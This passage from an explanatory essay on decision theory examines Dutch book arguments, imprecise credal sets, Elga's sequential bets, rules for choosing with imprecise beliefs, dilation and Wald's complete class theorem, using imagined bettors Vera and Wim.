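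Some defenders of the bookmaking argument respond by leaving out the opponent. In *Dutch Books*, Diecidue and Wakker (2002) restate de Finetti's principle as a condition on one person's preferences at one time, which removes the strategic moves between bookmaker and bettor. They also show that a weaker version of the condition permits prices that break the addition axiom. This version applies only to gambles whose payouts never move in opposite directions from one outcome to another. The payouts of tickets on A and not-A do move in opposite directions, so the weaker condition would not require their prices to add up to 1. Removing the strategic problem therefore doesn't settle whether belief has to be precise.

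### Removing the opponent's advantage

To tell Vera and Wim apart, an observer can offer bets in a way that gives the other side no opportunity to use inside information. Daniel Ellsberg's two-urn problem from 1961 does this with a menu. Urn I contains 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn II contains 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. Each of four bets pays $100:

1. a red ball from urn I
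2. a black ball from urn I
3. a red ball from urn II
4. a black ball from urn II

Many people don't care which colour they bet on but prefer urn I to urn II. A single probability assignment cannot explain this. If someone is indifferent between red and black in urn II, they must give each colour a probability of 0.5, as in urn I, so all four bets should be equally attractive.

If a stranger offered Vera only the third bet, she might suspect that urn II held few red balls. But the experimenter offers both colours and lets her choose. As Morris points out, she can learn nothing about urn II's contents from this offer, even if the experimenter knows them, so fear of an informed opponent gives her no reason to prefer urn I. If Wim's credal set for urn II runs from 0 to 1, he has a reason to prefer urn I, since some members of the set give his chosen colour almost no chance. Many apparently rational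 people choose as Wim would, and Morris accepts that hidden information does not explain their choices.

Tickets on the ship need a different design, because the stranger may know whether it docked. Suppose a coin toss decides whether he must offer to buy or to sell, a random draw sets the price, and he has to honour the trade if the other person accepts. His offer is then no evidence about A. Vera will buy at any price below 0.5 and sell at any price above it, so she no longer has a spread. Wim will still refuse to trade at any price between 0.3 and 0.7.

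This test works only if they decide after the coin toss. If they had to accept or refuse a price of 0.5 before the toss, both would face an even chance of buying or selling. Whatever probability q a member of Wim's credal set assigns to A, the average of q − 0.5 and 0.5 − q is zero. The deal therefore has an expected value of zero under every member, and Wim would accept it if someone added a cent. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa used similar reasoning against Ellsberg in 1961. Someone who tosses a coin to choose a colour in urn II has an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so Raiffa saw no reason to prefer urn I. A defender of imprecise belief can answer that once the coin has landed, the bet is again on one particular colour, so the original reason for hesitating still applies.

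An observer could also ask how firmly someone refuses. Lewandowski, Woźny and Jakubczyk (2026), in *Loss aversion or preference imprecision?*, distinguish people who clearly prefer not to bet from people who cannot decide and decline out of caution. Besides the usual buying and selling prices, they measure the price above which a person definitely prefers not to buy and the price below which the person definitely prefers not to sell. The seller issues a new ticket, as Vera does, so attachment to something already owned does not affect the prices.

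| Boundary | Vera | Wim |
|---|---|---|
| Highest price for buying | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Definitely prefers not to buy above | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Definitely prefers not to sell below | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Lowest price for selling | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Vera thinks a ticket is worth 0.3, so she is sure she should not buy it from a customer at 0.5. Wim is not sure whether he should buy it, because his credal set, the set of probabilities he considers possible, includes some on which the ticket is worth 0.7. Suppose an assistant has already bought such a ticket for each of them at 0.5, and they can pay to cancel the purchase. Vera will pay up to 0.2. Wim will pay nothing if he follows the economist Truman Bewley's rule of changing his position only when the change is better on every probability in his credal set.

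A firm refusal can also come from loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. Lewandowski and colleagues use the firm part of the spread to measure it. Someone with loss aversion may firmly reject both sides of an even bet on a fair coin, where nobody can have inside information. The four prices therefore separate indecision from firm dislike, but the observer still needs something like the coin toss to find out whether the opponent causes the dislike.

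Morris suggests a further test for cases in which an observer cannot control the offers. Almost any single refusal can be explained by assuming that someone else has the right information. But suppose Vera's refusals to bet on one ship make sense only if 40% of the crowd is informed, and her refusals to bet on a similar ship make sense only if nobody is, although the crowd has not changed. If each refusal requires a different assumption about what other people know, Morris would accept that she dislikes uncertainty itself.

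Hidden information may matter even in bets on nature, although nature does not choose which bets to offer. Bewley described entrepreneurs as people willing to bet on events whose probabilities nobody has told them, such as whether a new technology will work. Morris replies that an entrepreneur can learn from other people's inaction. If nobody has tried a promising project, perhaps others looked into it and found a reason to stay away.

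### Habit or judgement

Morris suggests that people who prefer urn I when all four bets are on offer are applying a sensible habit in the wrong place. He writes that someone who asks for odds at which you would bet either way is "probably about to exploit you". People who have learned to be careful in such situations may stay careful when there is nothing to fear. He compares this habit to the rules of thumb that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky identified, which often work well but sometimes cause mistakes. The habit would rarely be a mistake in markets, where someone who knows more can often profit from one's decision. He therefore sees little need to explain financial asset prices by aversion to uncertainty.

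Some evidence links the caution to betting. In *What I Disbelieve* (2026), participants considered an Ellsberg-style urn with three colours, and 48.97% made paradoxical choices in the first round of bets. When the study measured how strongly people disbelieved that each colour would come up, only 8.62% showed aversion to the unknown proportions. If people's caution came entirely from their beliefs, one might expect it in both measures. Participants could also express neutrality when betting, and the share who showed the aversion fell significantly over four rounds, so some of the first choices may have done little more than break a tie. But the gap between the two measures doesn't show that the participants had precise beliefs. Someone whose credal set for black runs from 0 to 2/3 may disbelieve black no more strongly than red, which has a known probability of 1/3, and still prefer to bet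 on red.

Those who think the caution is rational deny that it is a habit left over from dealing with cheats. Bewley rejected the explanation from mutual suspicion in 1986 because he found it hard to reconcile with people's usual fondness for their own decisions. Ellsberg reported that a number of sophisticated people, including Savage himself, kept their choices after reconsidering them in light of Savage's axioms. A mere habit should weaken once someone notices it and sees that it does not apply. Persistence on reflection therefore makes the comparison with an automatic rule of thumb less convincing, though it does not prove that the caution is rational, since people can remain attached to a mistake.

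Defenders of imprecise probability can also give a reason for the caution. Vera's evidence about urn I supports a probability of 0.5, while her evidence about urn II supports no particular number. Assigning 0.5 to red in both cases would not record that difference. Morris would agree that she lacks information about urn II. Following Borel, he treats the true probability of an event as the one the best-informed people would share, so not knowing it means there is something relevant to find out. He thinks this missing information matters to her decision only if the person on the other side of the bet might have it, whereas a defender of credal sets thinks it matters even if nobody does.

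Supporters of the two accounts can therefore agree about what Vera and Wim know and still disagree about whether Wim should bet on urn II. The neighbours' refusals cannot settle that disagreement. Vera maximizes expected utility when she turns down both sides of a bet at 0.5, so her refusal alone is not evidence against expected utility theory. The possibility that the stranger is informed does not refute the claim that Wim's beliefs are imprecise, because he would refuse the same bets if the stranger knew nothing. To infer either neighbour's beliefs, an observer has to know who proposed the bet, who chose the sides and the price, and what else each neighbour stood to gain or lose if the ship docked.

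## Refusing a sure gain: Elga's two bets and the rules for choosing with imprecise beliefs

Wim's credal set contains every probability of A from 0.3 to 0.7, so he will not buy a ticket on A at 0.4 or sell one at 0.6. These refusals never expose him to a sure loss. But making both trades would gain him 0.2 whether or not the ship docked, and he misses that gain if he turns down each trade when it is offered.

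Alan Hájek uses the term "Czech book" for a set of bets that guarantees a gain. For an agent with two-sided prices, every Dutch book has a matching Czech book, because reversing all the trades turns the sure loss into a sure gain of the same size. Wim, by contrast, may refuse every bet in a Czech book even though his prices allow no Dutch book.

Bradley answers this worry with his urn of 30 red marbles and 70 that are yellow or blue. Tickets on red, yellow and blue are priced at 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, so all three cost 0.5, and exactly one of them pays out 1. His very cautious agent would pay nothing for the yellow or the blue ticket by itself. But if all three tickets come as a single offer, they leave the agent 0.5 richer whatever the colour, so by dominance it should accept. The package principle does not prevent this, because the agent has no preference about buying or selling the yellow or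 the blue ticket at 0.1. Bradley's answer covers only bets that an agent considers all at once.

### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, presents the bets one after the other. His bets A and B amount to these trades:

- The sale: Wim sells 25 tickets on A at 0.6 each. He loses 10 if A is true and gains 15 if it is false.
- The purchase: Wim buys 25 tickets on A at 0.4 each. He gains 15 if A is true and loses 10 if it is false.

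The stranger offers the purchase as soon as Wim has decided about the sale. Wim knows from the start that both offers are coming and that his opinion about A will not change in between. He cares only about money and values every euro equally. If he accepts both offers, he gains 5 euros for certain, and if he refuses both, he gains nothing.

Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent in this position accepts at least one offer. It need not accept both, because an agent that is nearly certain of A does better with the purchase alone. For an agent with a precise credence p in A, the sale has an expected value of 15 − 25p, which is positive when p is below 0.6. The purchase has an expected value of 25p − 10, which is positive when p is above 0.4. Every p makes at least one of these values positive, so an expected-utility maximizer always accepts at least one offer. Across Wim's credal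 set, however, the expected value of each trade ranges from −2.5 to 7.5.

Wim can't defend refusing both trades by saying that the stranger may have come from the harbour. Together the trades earn him 5 euros whatever happens to the ship, so nobody's knowledge of the ship can turn that gain into a loss. The same problem arises whenever an agent's buying price is below its selling price, because someone can offer it a purchase and a sale at prices in between. Wim's spread is 0.4 per ticket, so he can miss a sure gain of almost that much, and the agent that never trades can miss almost 1.

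Elga concludes from this that perfect rationality requires precise probabilities. He argues by elimination, rejecting each of the ways an imprecise agent might choose.

Many rules simply allow Wim to refuse both offers. Elga finds this absurd but admits that he has "no additional arguments" and can only ask readers to imagine someone refusing both. Others had already accepted such refusals. Levi thought that requiring choices made at different times to fit a single probability function would impose "an excessive rigidity" on people's judgements. Teddy Seidenfeld had heard that General George C. Marshall defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of a bet at odds of 1 to 2. Seidenfeld was sure that "cowards may be rational", though he did not know whether a spread showed cowardice.

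Wim could instead bet as if his credence were 0.5, the midpoint of his range, and accept both offers. Elga thinks this defeats the purpose of imprecise belief. He imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste from a bag. If the evidence can't justify a credence of exactly 0.45 that more toothpaste will follow, it can't justify a price of exactly $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if it does.

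Sarah Moss found a further fault in the midpoint rule, which Elga (2012) acknowledged in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. An agent that follows the rule may bet in a way that no agent with precise probabilities would. In Walley's football match, for example, the midpoints for a win, a draw and a loss are 5/12, 3/8 and 1/6, which add up to 23/24. An agent that sold one ticket on each result at these prices would collect 23/24 and pay out 1.

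Another proposal is that Wim's credal set narrows to match his choices. Refusing the sale makes sense only if A has a probability of at least 0.6, so after refusing he would drop every lower probability and then accept the purchase. Elga objects that Wim would be changing his mind about the ship without new evidence. By the same rule, someone unsure about the weather would become confident of rain by putting on a poncho.

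The two remaining proposals leave Wim's beliefs alone. Under the first, if he refuses the sale, he must form a plan to accept the purchase and then carry it out. Under the second, each refusal can be rational by itself, but the sequence of two refusals is not. Elga answers both with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. Suppose that on Monday she refuses the sale and then considers the purchase, and on Tuesday she considers only the purchase. Her beliefs are the same on both days, and so are the possible results of accepting or refusing the purchase. Elga infers that rationality can't require her to accept it on Monday but leave her free to refuse it on Tuesday. If breaking a plan doesn't bother her, Elga finds a rule against breaking plans no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors.

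This argument assumes that only the results still open to Sally can matter to her choice. Theorists of resolute choice, such as David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, reject that assumption because people who keep to their plans sometimes satisfy their desires better than people who reconsider at every step. For example, an agent in Sally's position who keeps to their plan never gives up the 5 euros by refusing both bets.

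### Three rules for choosing

Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, gives exact definitions of the main rules for choosing with a credal set. Three of them matter most here:

- Maximality permits an option unless some single alternative has a higher expected value according to every member of the credal set.
- E-admissibility, which comes from Levi, permits an option only if at least one member gives it an expected value at least as high as that of every alternative.
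- The worst-case rule looks at the lowest expected value that any member gives each option, and requires the option for which this lowest value is highest.

Suppose the stranger makes both offers at once, so that Wim has four options.

| Option | Value if A has probability 0.3 | Value if A has probability 0.5 | Value if A has probability 0.7 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale only | 7.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
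| Purchase only | −2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three rules forbid refusing both trades, because accepting both is better at every probability. Maximality and E-admissibility permit each of the other options, since the sale alone is best at 0.3, accepting both is best at 0.5, and the purchase alone is best at 0.7. The worst-case rule requires Wim to accept both.

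Maximality and E-admissibility can also give different results. Suppose Wim must choose between the sale, the purchase and 2 euros in cash. Whatever the probability of A, at least one of the trades has an expected value of 2.5 euros or more. The cash therefore doesn't have the highest expected value under any probability in his credal set, and E-admissibility forbids it. Maximality permits the cash, because it beats the sale if A has probability 0.7 and the purchase if A has probability 0.3, and the worst-case rule requires Wim to take it.

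Chandler proves that, in a single choice, none of these rules permits an option if another is better in every outcome. A looser rule, interval dominance, sometimes permits such an option, because it rules out an option only if its highest expected value is below the lowest expected value of some alternative. It would let Wim pay 0.1 for a ticket he could have for free, because the highest expected value of the paid ticket, after the price, is 0.6, and the lowest expected value of the free one is 0.3. Bradley's answer to Czech books works only for agents whose rule respects dominance, which he treats as a condition that any good rule must meet.

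### The same bets in sequence

If Wim looks at each trade in isolation, the worst-case rule tells him to refuse it, since its lowest value is −2.5. He would then miss the sure gain, and Elga at first counted a version of this rule among those that allow two refusals. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defended the rule against him. Elga conceded the point, which Seidenfeld had also pressed on him by email. The reasoning works backwards from the second offer:

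1. If Wim has made the sale, the purchase completes a certain gain of 5, while refusing it leaves him with a lowest value of −2.5. He will accept it.
2. If he has refused the sale, the purchase has a lowest value of −2.5 and refusing it is worth 0. He will refuse it.
3. He can foresee both responses, so making the sale leads to a gain of 5 and refusing it leads to 0. He makes the sale and then accepts the purchase.

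Foresight doesn't help in the same way under E-admissibility or maximality, because these rules leave Wim free to accept or refuse the purchase whatever he did before. To apply Chandler's proof to Wim, suppose one member of his credal set assigns a probability of 0.7 to A and 0.5 to his accepting the purchase, whether or not he makes the sale. On those probabilities, the expected value of making the sale is the average of 5 and −2.5, or 1.25. The expected value of refusing it is the average of 7.5 and 0, or 3.75, so Wim may refuse the sale. When the purchase comes, its expected value is −2.5 on the member that assigns A a probability of 0.3, so he may refuse that too.

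| Rule | One trade by itself | Both offers at once | Both offers in sequence, with foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Permits accepting or refusing | Forbids refusing both | Permits refusing both |
| E-admissibility | Permits accepting or refusing | Forbids refusing both | Permits refusing both |
| Worst-case rule | Requires refusing | Requires accepting both | Requires accepting both |

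Chandler also questions Elga's premise. It does not follow from dominance, because Wim never faces a direct choice between accepting both offers and refusing both. At the first offer he chooses only whether to make the sale, and by the second he has already made that decision. Chandler formulates a weaker premise, which applies only if the agent knows its own credal set, is certain that it will choose rationally later and expects to remember what it did. The worst-case rule satisfies this premise, and Elga gives no reason to insist on the stronger one. Chandler's defence does not extend to maximality, E-admissibility and interval dominance, which violate even the weaker premise, so anyone who accepts that premise must give up those rules.

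The worst-case rule has its own drawbacks. Sahlin and Weirich note that it violates some classical axioms of decision theory. It also makes Wim refuse the purchase when it is offered alone but accept it after a sale. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, does not think this difference in Wim's choices is a fault. Sally is in the same position on both days, but Wim's position changes because the purchase is risky by itself and guarantees him a profit once he has made the sale.

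Mahtani objects to the assumption that Wim can foresee his own choices, because she thinks that people with imprecise beliefs bet erratically. Someone who glances at a jar and has to say whether it holds at least 150 sweets may answer yes or no on a whim. If Wim is like this, he can't predict what he will do about the purchase, so he can't reason backward from it. Mahtani takes such instability to be a mark of imprecise belief, so she thinks the defence misdescribes the people it is about. But an agent that follows the worst-case rule bets predictably and can reason backward. Her objection therefore counts more against the rule as an account of ordinary people than against the possibility of an agent that has imprecise beliefs and never misses out on the 5 euros.

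### Accepting the refusals or planning ahead

Another response is to deny that refusing both bets is always irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele defend rules that merely permit refusing both, and argue that the worst-case rule gives counterintuitive advice in other cases. They add that if Elga's argument worked, a similar one would show that no two goods are ever incomparable, which they think is too strong a conclusion. They accept that a rational agent may gain nothing when it could have gained 5 for certain. That is a real drawback, but Wim isn't exploited, because he ends with the money he started with and the stranger gains nothing from him.

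Moss compares Wim's situation to a moral dilemma. On her account, his credal set does not settle what he should do, because his choice also depends on which precise credence he identifies with when he acts. If he identifies with 0.5 throughout, he accepts both offers. If he identifies with 0.7 when the sale comes and with 0.3 when the purchase comes, he refuses both. This helps explain why people have conflicting intuitions about the case. It also means that someone who knew Wim's full credal set and values still could not tell what he would do.

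Acting on one precise credence at a time creates a difficulty with Ellsberg's urns, because no single credence justifies preferring a bet on urn I both to a bet on one colour in urn II and to a bet on the other. The worst-case rule does justify that preference. Bradley argued in 2019 that Moss's theory and two others have trouble with a version of Ellsberg's choices.

Wim could also choose a plan for both offers before the first one arrives. The four rows of the table above are then his four possible plans, and all three rules forbid the plan of refusing both. Mahtani thinks proposals of this kind have the right form, because they can allow erratic betting in general but forbid it where several choices belong together. She imagines a bookie who comes back after five minutes because the betting slips have blown away. Someone who accepted his bets the first time might refuse them the second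 time without being irrational. A theory of planning would have to explain why Elga's two offers belong together when the bookie's two visits do not, and it would still have to answer the argument about Sally.

An agent that judges whole sequences of bets also has to remember what it has already done. If Wim can't remember whether he made the sale, he can't tell whether refusing the purchase would complete the forbidden plan. By contrast, Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* that an agent with precise credences can forget its earlier bets and still be safe from a Dutch book over time, provided it updates by conditionalization.

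Peden and colleagues also recall a challenge from the economist Peter Hammond. If Wim cares about how his choices fit together, he could have preferences about combinations of past and present choices, instead of following a special rule. Hammond argued from there towards the orthodox theory, and defenders of planning should say where they reject his arguments. In Elga's example, planning already makes Wim look orthodox, because each plan that remains maximizes expected value for some precise probability of A. Someone who saw only these two decisions could not tell that his beliefs were imprecise.

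### Paying to avoid information

An imprecise agent can also lose a gain by learning something. Evidence normally narrows a credal set, but sometimes it widens the range of probabilities for a claim, which theorists call dilation. In a version of a well-known example by the philosopher Roger White, a friend writes "docked" (for Wim's ship) on one side of a fair coin and "not docked" on the other, with the true statement on the heads side. She uses paint to hide which side is heads, then tosses the coin.

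Before Wim looks, every member of his credal set gives heads a probability of 0.5. If he sees "docked", the coin landed heads exactly if the ship docked, so his probabilities for heads then range from 0.3 to 0.7. If he sees "not docked", the coin landed heads exactly if the ship did not dock, so they also range from 0.3 to 0.7.

Now suppose the friend will sell him 25 tickets on heads at 0.4 each. If he decides without looking, the trade is worth 25 × 0.5 − 10 = 2.5 according to every member, and he accepts it. If he looks first, the trade's lowest value becomes 25 × 0.3 − 10 = −2.5, and the worst-case rule makes him refuse. He can foresee that looking, though free, would make him turn down a trade now worth 2.5, so he would pay up to 2.5 to keep the coin covered. Elga cites this kind of behaviour, which he credits Seidenfeld with discovering, as a reason some people find the worst-case rule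 counterintuitive.

An expected-utility maximizer never has to do this. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that free information cannot lower the expected value of such an agent's decision. Suppose Vera's credence in A is 0.8. If she sees "docked", the trade is worth 10 and she accepts it. If she sees "not docked", it is worth −5 and she refuses. She is equally likely to see either, so looking first is worth 5 on average, twice as much as deciding without looking.

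White's own objection was about belief. Wim knows that his probabilities for heads will range from 0.3 to 0.7 whatever he sees, so it seems they should already have that range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the two possible later belief states have the same range but differ in which committee members hold which probabilities. The member who gives A a probability of 0.7 will give heads 0.7 after seeing "docked" and 0.3 after seeing "not docked", while the member who gives A 0.3 will do the reverse. Both members update correctly, and they disagree about heads afterwards because they disagreed about the ship beforehand.

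This makes the widening less mysterious, but a worst-case agent would still pay to keep the coin covered. Wim would have no reason to pay if he could commit himself to buying the tickets whatever he saw, because that plan would be worth 2.5 according to every member of his credal set. But once he has looked, the worst-case rule requires him to break the commitment. Dilation therefore raises the same question as the sale and the purchase, which is whether an agent should carry out a plan that its rule no longer recommends.

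### Testing the rules for updating

Credal sets can also fail to narrow when they should. An agent that knows nothing about a coin's bias may have a credal set that ranges from 0 to 1 for heads. If it updates every member by conditionalization, 100 heads in a row leave the range unchanged, because some members assign heads a probability that no amount of evidence changes. A newer method called Alpha Cut discards members that predicted the evidence poorly. It removes any member that gave the evidence a probability less than α times the highest probability given by any member, where α is a number between 0 and 1.

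Peden and colleagues compared these methods in simulated betting on coins with biases from 0.1 to 0.9. In each round, an agent saw four new tosses and was then offered a random price for a ticket on heads. It could buy the ticket, take the other side of the bet at the same price, or abstain. Each test lasted 1,000 rounds, and the agents remembered all the earlier tosses.

An agent called Stan had precise credences and initially treated every coin bias as equally likely. The imprecise agents started with credences in heads ranging from 0.01 to 0.99. They judged each bet by giving a weight of 3/4 to its highest expected value and 1/4 to its lowest, a rule that had done best for imprecise agents in earlier tests. With ordinary updating, they matched Stan on moderately biased coins but earned less on extremely biased ones. Alpha Cut, with α set at 0.75, did no better.

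One round shows how they fell behind. Suppose eight of nine tosses have landed heads and the price is 0.7. Stan's credence in heads is about 0.82, so he bets on heads. The imprecise agent's range still runs from about 0.08 to 0.98, and with its optimistic weighting it bets on tails. An agent with the same range that followed the worst-case rule would abstain and miss an average gain of about 0.12, by Stan's estimate.

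Alpha Cut can even make the agent vulnerable to a Dutch book again. It trims the credal set in favour of heads when the agent considers a bet on heads, and in favour of tails when the bet is on tails. After three heads and one tail, the lowest probability is about 0.74 for heads and 0.72 for tails. If a ticket on each outcome costs 0.6 and pays 1 if it wins, the agent buys both for 1.2, receives 1 and loses 0.2 for certain. The agent is free to refuse, but it buys both tickets because Alpha Cut puts the lowest probability of each outcome above the ticket's price.

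Another method, the philosopher Henry Kyburg's Calibration, earned more money. It sets an agent's range for heads using a statistical confidence interval for the coin's bias. An earlier study had found that one such agent matched Stan despite starting with a range from 0 to 1, but the agent used a significance level of 0.5, far looser than scientists normally use. Agents that update by Calibration are also still vulnerable to Dutch books spread over time. The results also do not show that precise beliefs earn more in general, because Stan's starting assumptions suited a simple task in which every toss was informative and no evidence caused dilation.

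## When declining is itself a choice: whole policies and the complete class theorem

An agent that refuses a bet with a stranger ends up where it started. Ramsey thought that life seldom offers such an easy way out. In "Truth and Probability" he remarked that whenever we go to the station we are betting that a train will run, and that if we doubted it enough we would decline the bet and stay at home. But staying at home has consequences too, and we can't avoid choosing between going and staying. If Vera stays at home and the train runs, for example, she misses her sister's wedding.

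Other writers tried to get this compulsion from the rules of a game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1976 argument by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter that incoherent prices are irrational when an opponent can force the agent to bet and dictate the side and the stake. They then tried to extend the verdict to agents in general. According to the encyclopedia, however, even a forced bettor might be lucky in the sides the opponent picks, and an agent free to refuse need not lose anything. Ramsey's example is harder to escape because it has no opponent, and Vera has to decide about the train whether or not anyone wants to bet with her.

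### Keeping the status quo

Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* models refusal by dropping the completeness axiom from Savage's theory and adding an assumption of inertia, which says that an agent leaves the status quo only for an alternative it prefers. Wim, whose credal set runs from 0.3 to 0.7, therefore keeps what he has unless a trade is better under every probability in the set. The central problem in the published version, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), is to make inertia precise and defend it as rational.

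The rule works only if the agent can identify a default and the default stays available. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status quo bias in decision making*, observed that most real decisions, unlike those in economics texts, include a status quo, such as doing nothing or sticking to an earlier decision. Gilboa and Wang (2017) give the example of Mary, who wakes up and goes to work. She could have resigned that morning, so keeping her job is a decision of a sort, though it would be odd to say she made one. But suppose Mary's contract ends on Friday and she must sign one of two new ones. She can't keep her old job, so inertia gives her no reason to choose one contract over the other.

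It also matters who sets the default. Suppose the stranger sends Wim a ticket on A with a bill for 0.69, which Wim can cancel by returning the ticket. Owning the ticket at that price is now his status quo. Cancelling would be a mistake if A has a probability of 0.7, so he pays, although he would never have chosen to buy a ticket above 0.3. The stranger then makes him the seller of another ticket on A at 0.31, again with a right to cancel. If Wim considers the two trades one at a time, he cancels neither and loses 0.38 whether or not the ship docked. If he could cancel both in one step, he would, because that is better by 0.38 whatever the probability of A. When Wim considers trades one at a time, Bewley's rule protects him from a sure loss if his default is to hold no bets, but not if an opponent can choose the default for him.

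### Judging a whole policy

When no option counts as doing nothing, we can still compare the options by their results. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a way to do this by comparing policies, each of which specifies what to do after every observation the agent might make. For Vera, an observation is an offer, and refusing is one of the actions a policy can specify.

Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, sets out the theory in terms of losses. In terms of gains, the average gain of a policy δ in a state θ is

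G(δ, θ) = Σ P(y given θ) × gain(δ(y), θ), summed over all observations y,

where δ(y) is what the policy does after y. One policy dominates another if its average gain is at least as high in every state and higher in at least one. Suppose there are finitely many states, observations and actions, and the agent may choose between policies at random. Wald's complete class theorem then states that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes

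Σ π(θ) × G(δ, θ), summed over all states θ,

for some prior π that gives every state a positive probability. So an agent that avoids dominated policies acts as if it maximizes expected utility, at least in that one problem.

In *Complete Class* (2018), the AI researcher Abram Demski prefers this argument to Dutch books and money pumps. Those arguments rely on hypothetical exploitation, and he sees no reason why an agent that cares only about results should change its actual decisions to suit a thought experiment. Under Wald's theorem, a critic can show the agent a better policy for the problem it really faces. The critic helps the agent instead of taking its money, so the agent gains nothing by refusing to deal.

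Suppose a stranger will make Vera one offer, either to sell her a ticket on A at 0.4 or to buy one from her at 0.6. She has to decide in advance how she will respond to each. He may choose the offer by tossing a coin, or he may know whether the ship docked and choose the offer that profits him. The table gives her average gain from each policy.

| Policy | Coin toss, ship docked | Coin toss, ship did not dock | Informed, ship docked | Informed, ship did not dock |
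|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept either offer | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept only a purchase | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Accept only a sale | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0 |

If Vera knows that he tosses a coin, only the first two columns matter. When the ship has docked, she gains 0.6 if he asks her to buy and loses 0.4 if he asks her to sell, which averages to a gain of 0.1. When it has not docked, the two results are swapped, so the average is the same. Refusing both offers is therefore dominated, and she can see this without having any opinion about the ship. But 0.1 is only an average, and she may lose 0.4 on the one trade she makes. In Elga's example, by contrast, the agent could make both trades and gain for certain.

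### Why an undominated policy fits a prior

With two states, a drawing is enough to prove the theorem. Plot each policy as a point, with its average gain if the ship docked on the horizontal axis and its average gain if it did not on the vertical axis. Accepting either offer is at (0.1, 0.1), refusing both at (0, 0), and the other two policies at (0.3, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.3). By choosing between policies at random, Vera can also reach every point on the lines between them and everything inside, so the attainable points fill a kite. The rest of the proof takes three steps:

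1. Every improvement on a policy lies above it, to its right, or both. If the policy is undominated, the kite contains no such point.
2. A straight line through the policy's point can then separate the kite from the region of improvements. This is the separating-hyperplane theorem again, which also connects Walley's buying prices to credal sets.
3. The line has an equation of the form w₁x + w₂y = c, where neither weight is negative. Dividing the weights by their sum turns them into probabilities. The whole kite lies on one side of the line, so no attainable policy has a higher expected gain on those probabilities.

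Conversely, if both probabilities are positive, a policy with the highest expected gain cannot be dominated, because a policy that did better in one state and no worse in the other would have a higher expected gain. With more states, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent replaces the line.

The separating lines for the policy of accepting either offer correspond to every probability of A from 0.4 to 0.6. Accepting only a purchase is best above 0.6, accepting only a sale is best below 0.4, and refusing both is not best at any probability.

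Demski shows why the proof needs random choice. Suppose three actions are worth (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1) in two states. No prior makes the first action best, yet without random choice it would be undominated, because each of the others is worse in one state. Tossing a fair coin between the other two dominates it, since that is worth 5.5 on average in each state.

### When the stranger may know the answer

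An informed stranger always picks the side on which Vera loses 0.4. If a known share m of the strangers who approach her are informed, accepting either offer gains her on average

0.1 × (1 − m) − 0.4 × m = 0.1 − 0.5m

whether or not the ship docked. This is zero when m is 0.2, the same share at which 0.4 and 0.6 were Vera's break-even prices. If m is 0.1, accepting gains 0.05 in both states and dominates refusing. If m is 0.3, accepting loses 0.05 in both states and refusing dominates it. The same refusal is wasteful in one crowd and wise in another.

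If Vera doesn't know what kind of stranger she is dealing with, she must consider all four columns of the table, and refusing both offers is undominated. Any policy of sometimes buying loses money when the stranger is informed and the ship did not dock, and any policy of sometimes selling loses money when he is informed and it did. By Wald's theorem, refusing is therefore optimal under some prior over ships and strangers. One such prior assigns probability 0.5 to A and, independently, 0.3 to the stranger being informed.

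So the theorem counts against only some refusals. It gives Vera a reason to accept offers from a stranger who she knows is tossing a coin, but not from one she knows nothing about. It also does not determine how suspicious she should be.

### The theorem's assumptions

Even the case against refusing a coin-tosser assumes some probabilities. G(δ, θ) averages over observations, so the theorem assumes how likely each offer is in each state. Demski thinks an argument for using probabilities should not start with any, and he proposes moving the uncertainty into the states. For instance, if a thermometer sometimes reads one degree when the true temperature is zero, there would be one state in which the thermometer is right and another in which it is wrong.

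If Vera's states include the result of the coin toss, refusing both offers is no longer dominated. Accepting an offer to buy loses 0.4 in the state where the coin selects a purchase and the ship did not dock, and a test of dominance doesn't allow gains in other states to offset that loss. Her refusal fits a prior that gives A a probability of 0.4 if the coin selects a purchase and 0.6 if it selects a sale. She would have those probabilities if one stranger in five were informed. They would be strange probabilities to hold about an ordinary coin, but the theorem allows them. Dividing the world into finer states leaves fewer policies dominated, so the theorem requires less of an agent.

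The theorem also assumes that the problem is finite. Demski first wrote that every undominated policy is optimal under some prior with no zero probabilities, but accepted a counterexample with infinitely many actions from a reader called jessicata in the comments on the essay. In the counterexample, an agent must announce a probability q that a coin will land heads, and the penalty is q² for tails and (1 − q)² for heads. Announcing 0 is undominated, because every other announcement does worse if the coin lands tails. But 0 is the best announcement only under a prior that gives heads zero probability. With finitely many actions, one can always tilt the separating line until every weight is positive.

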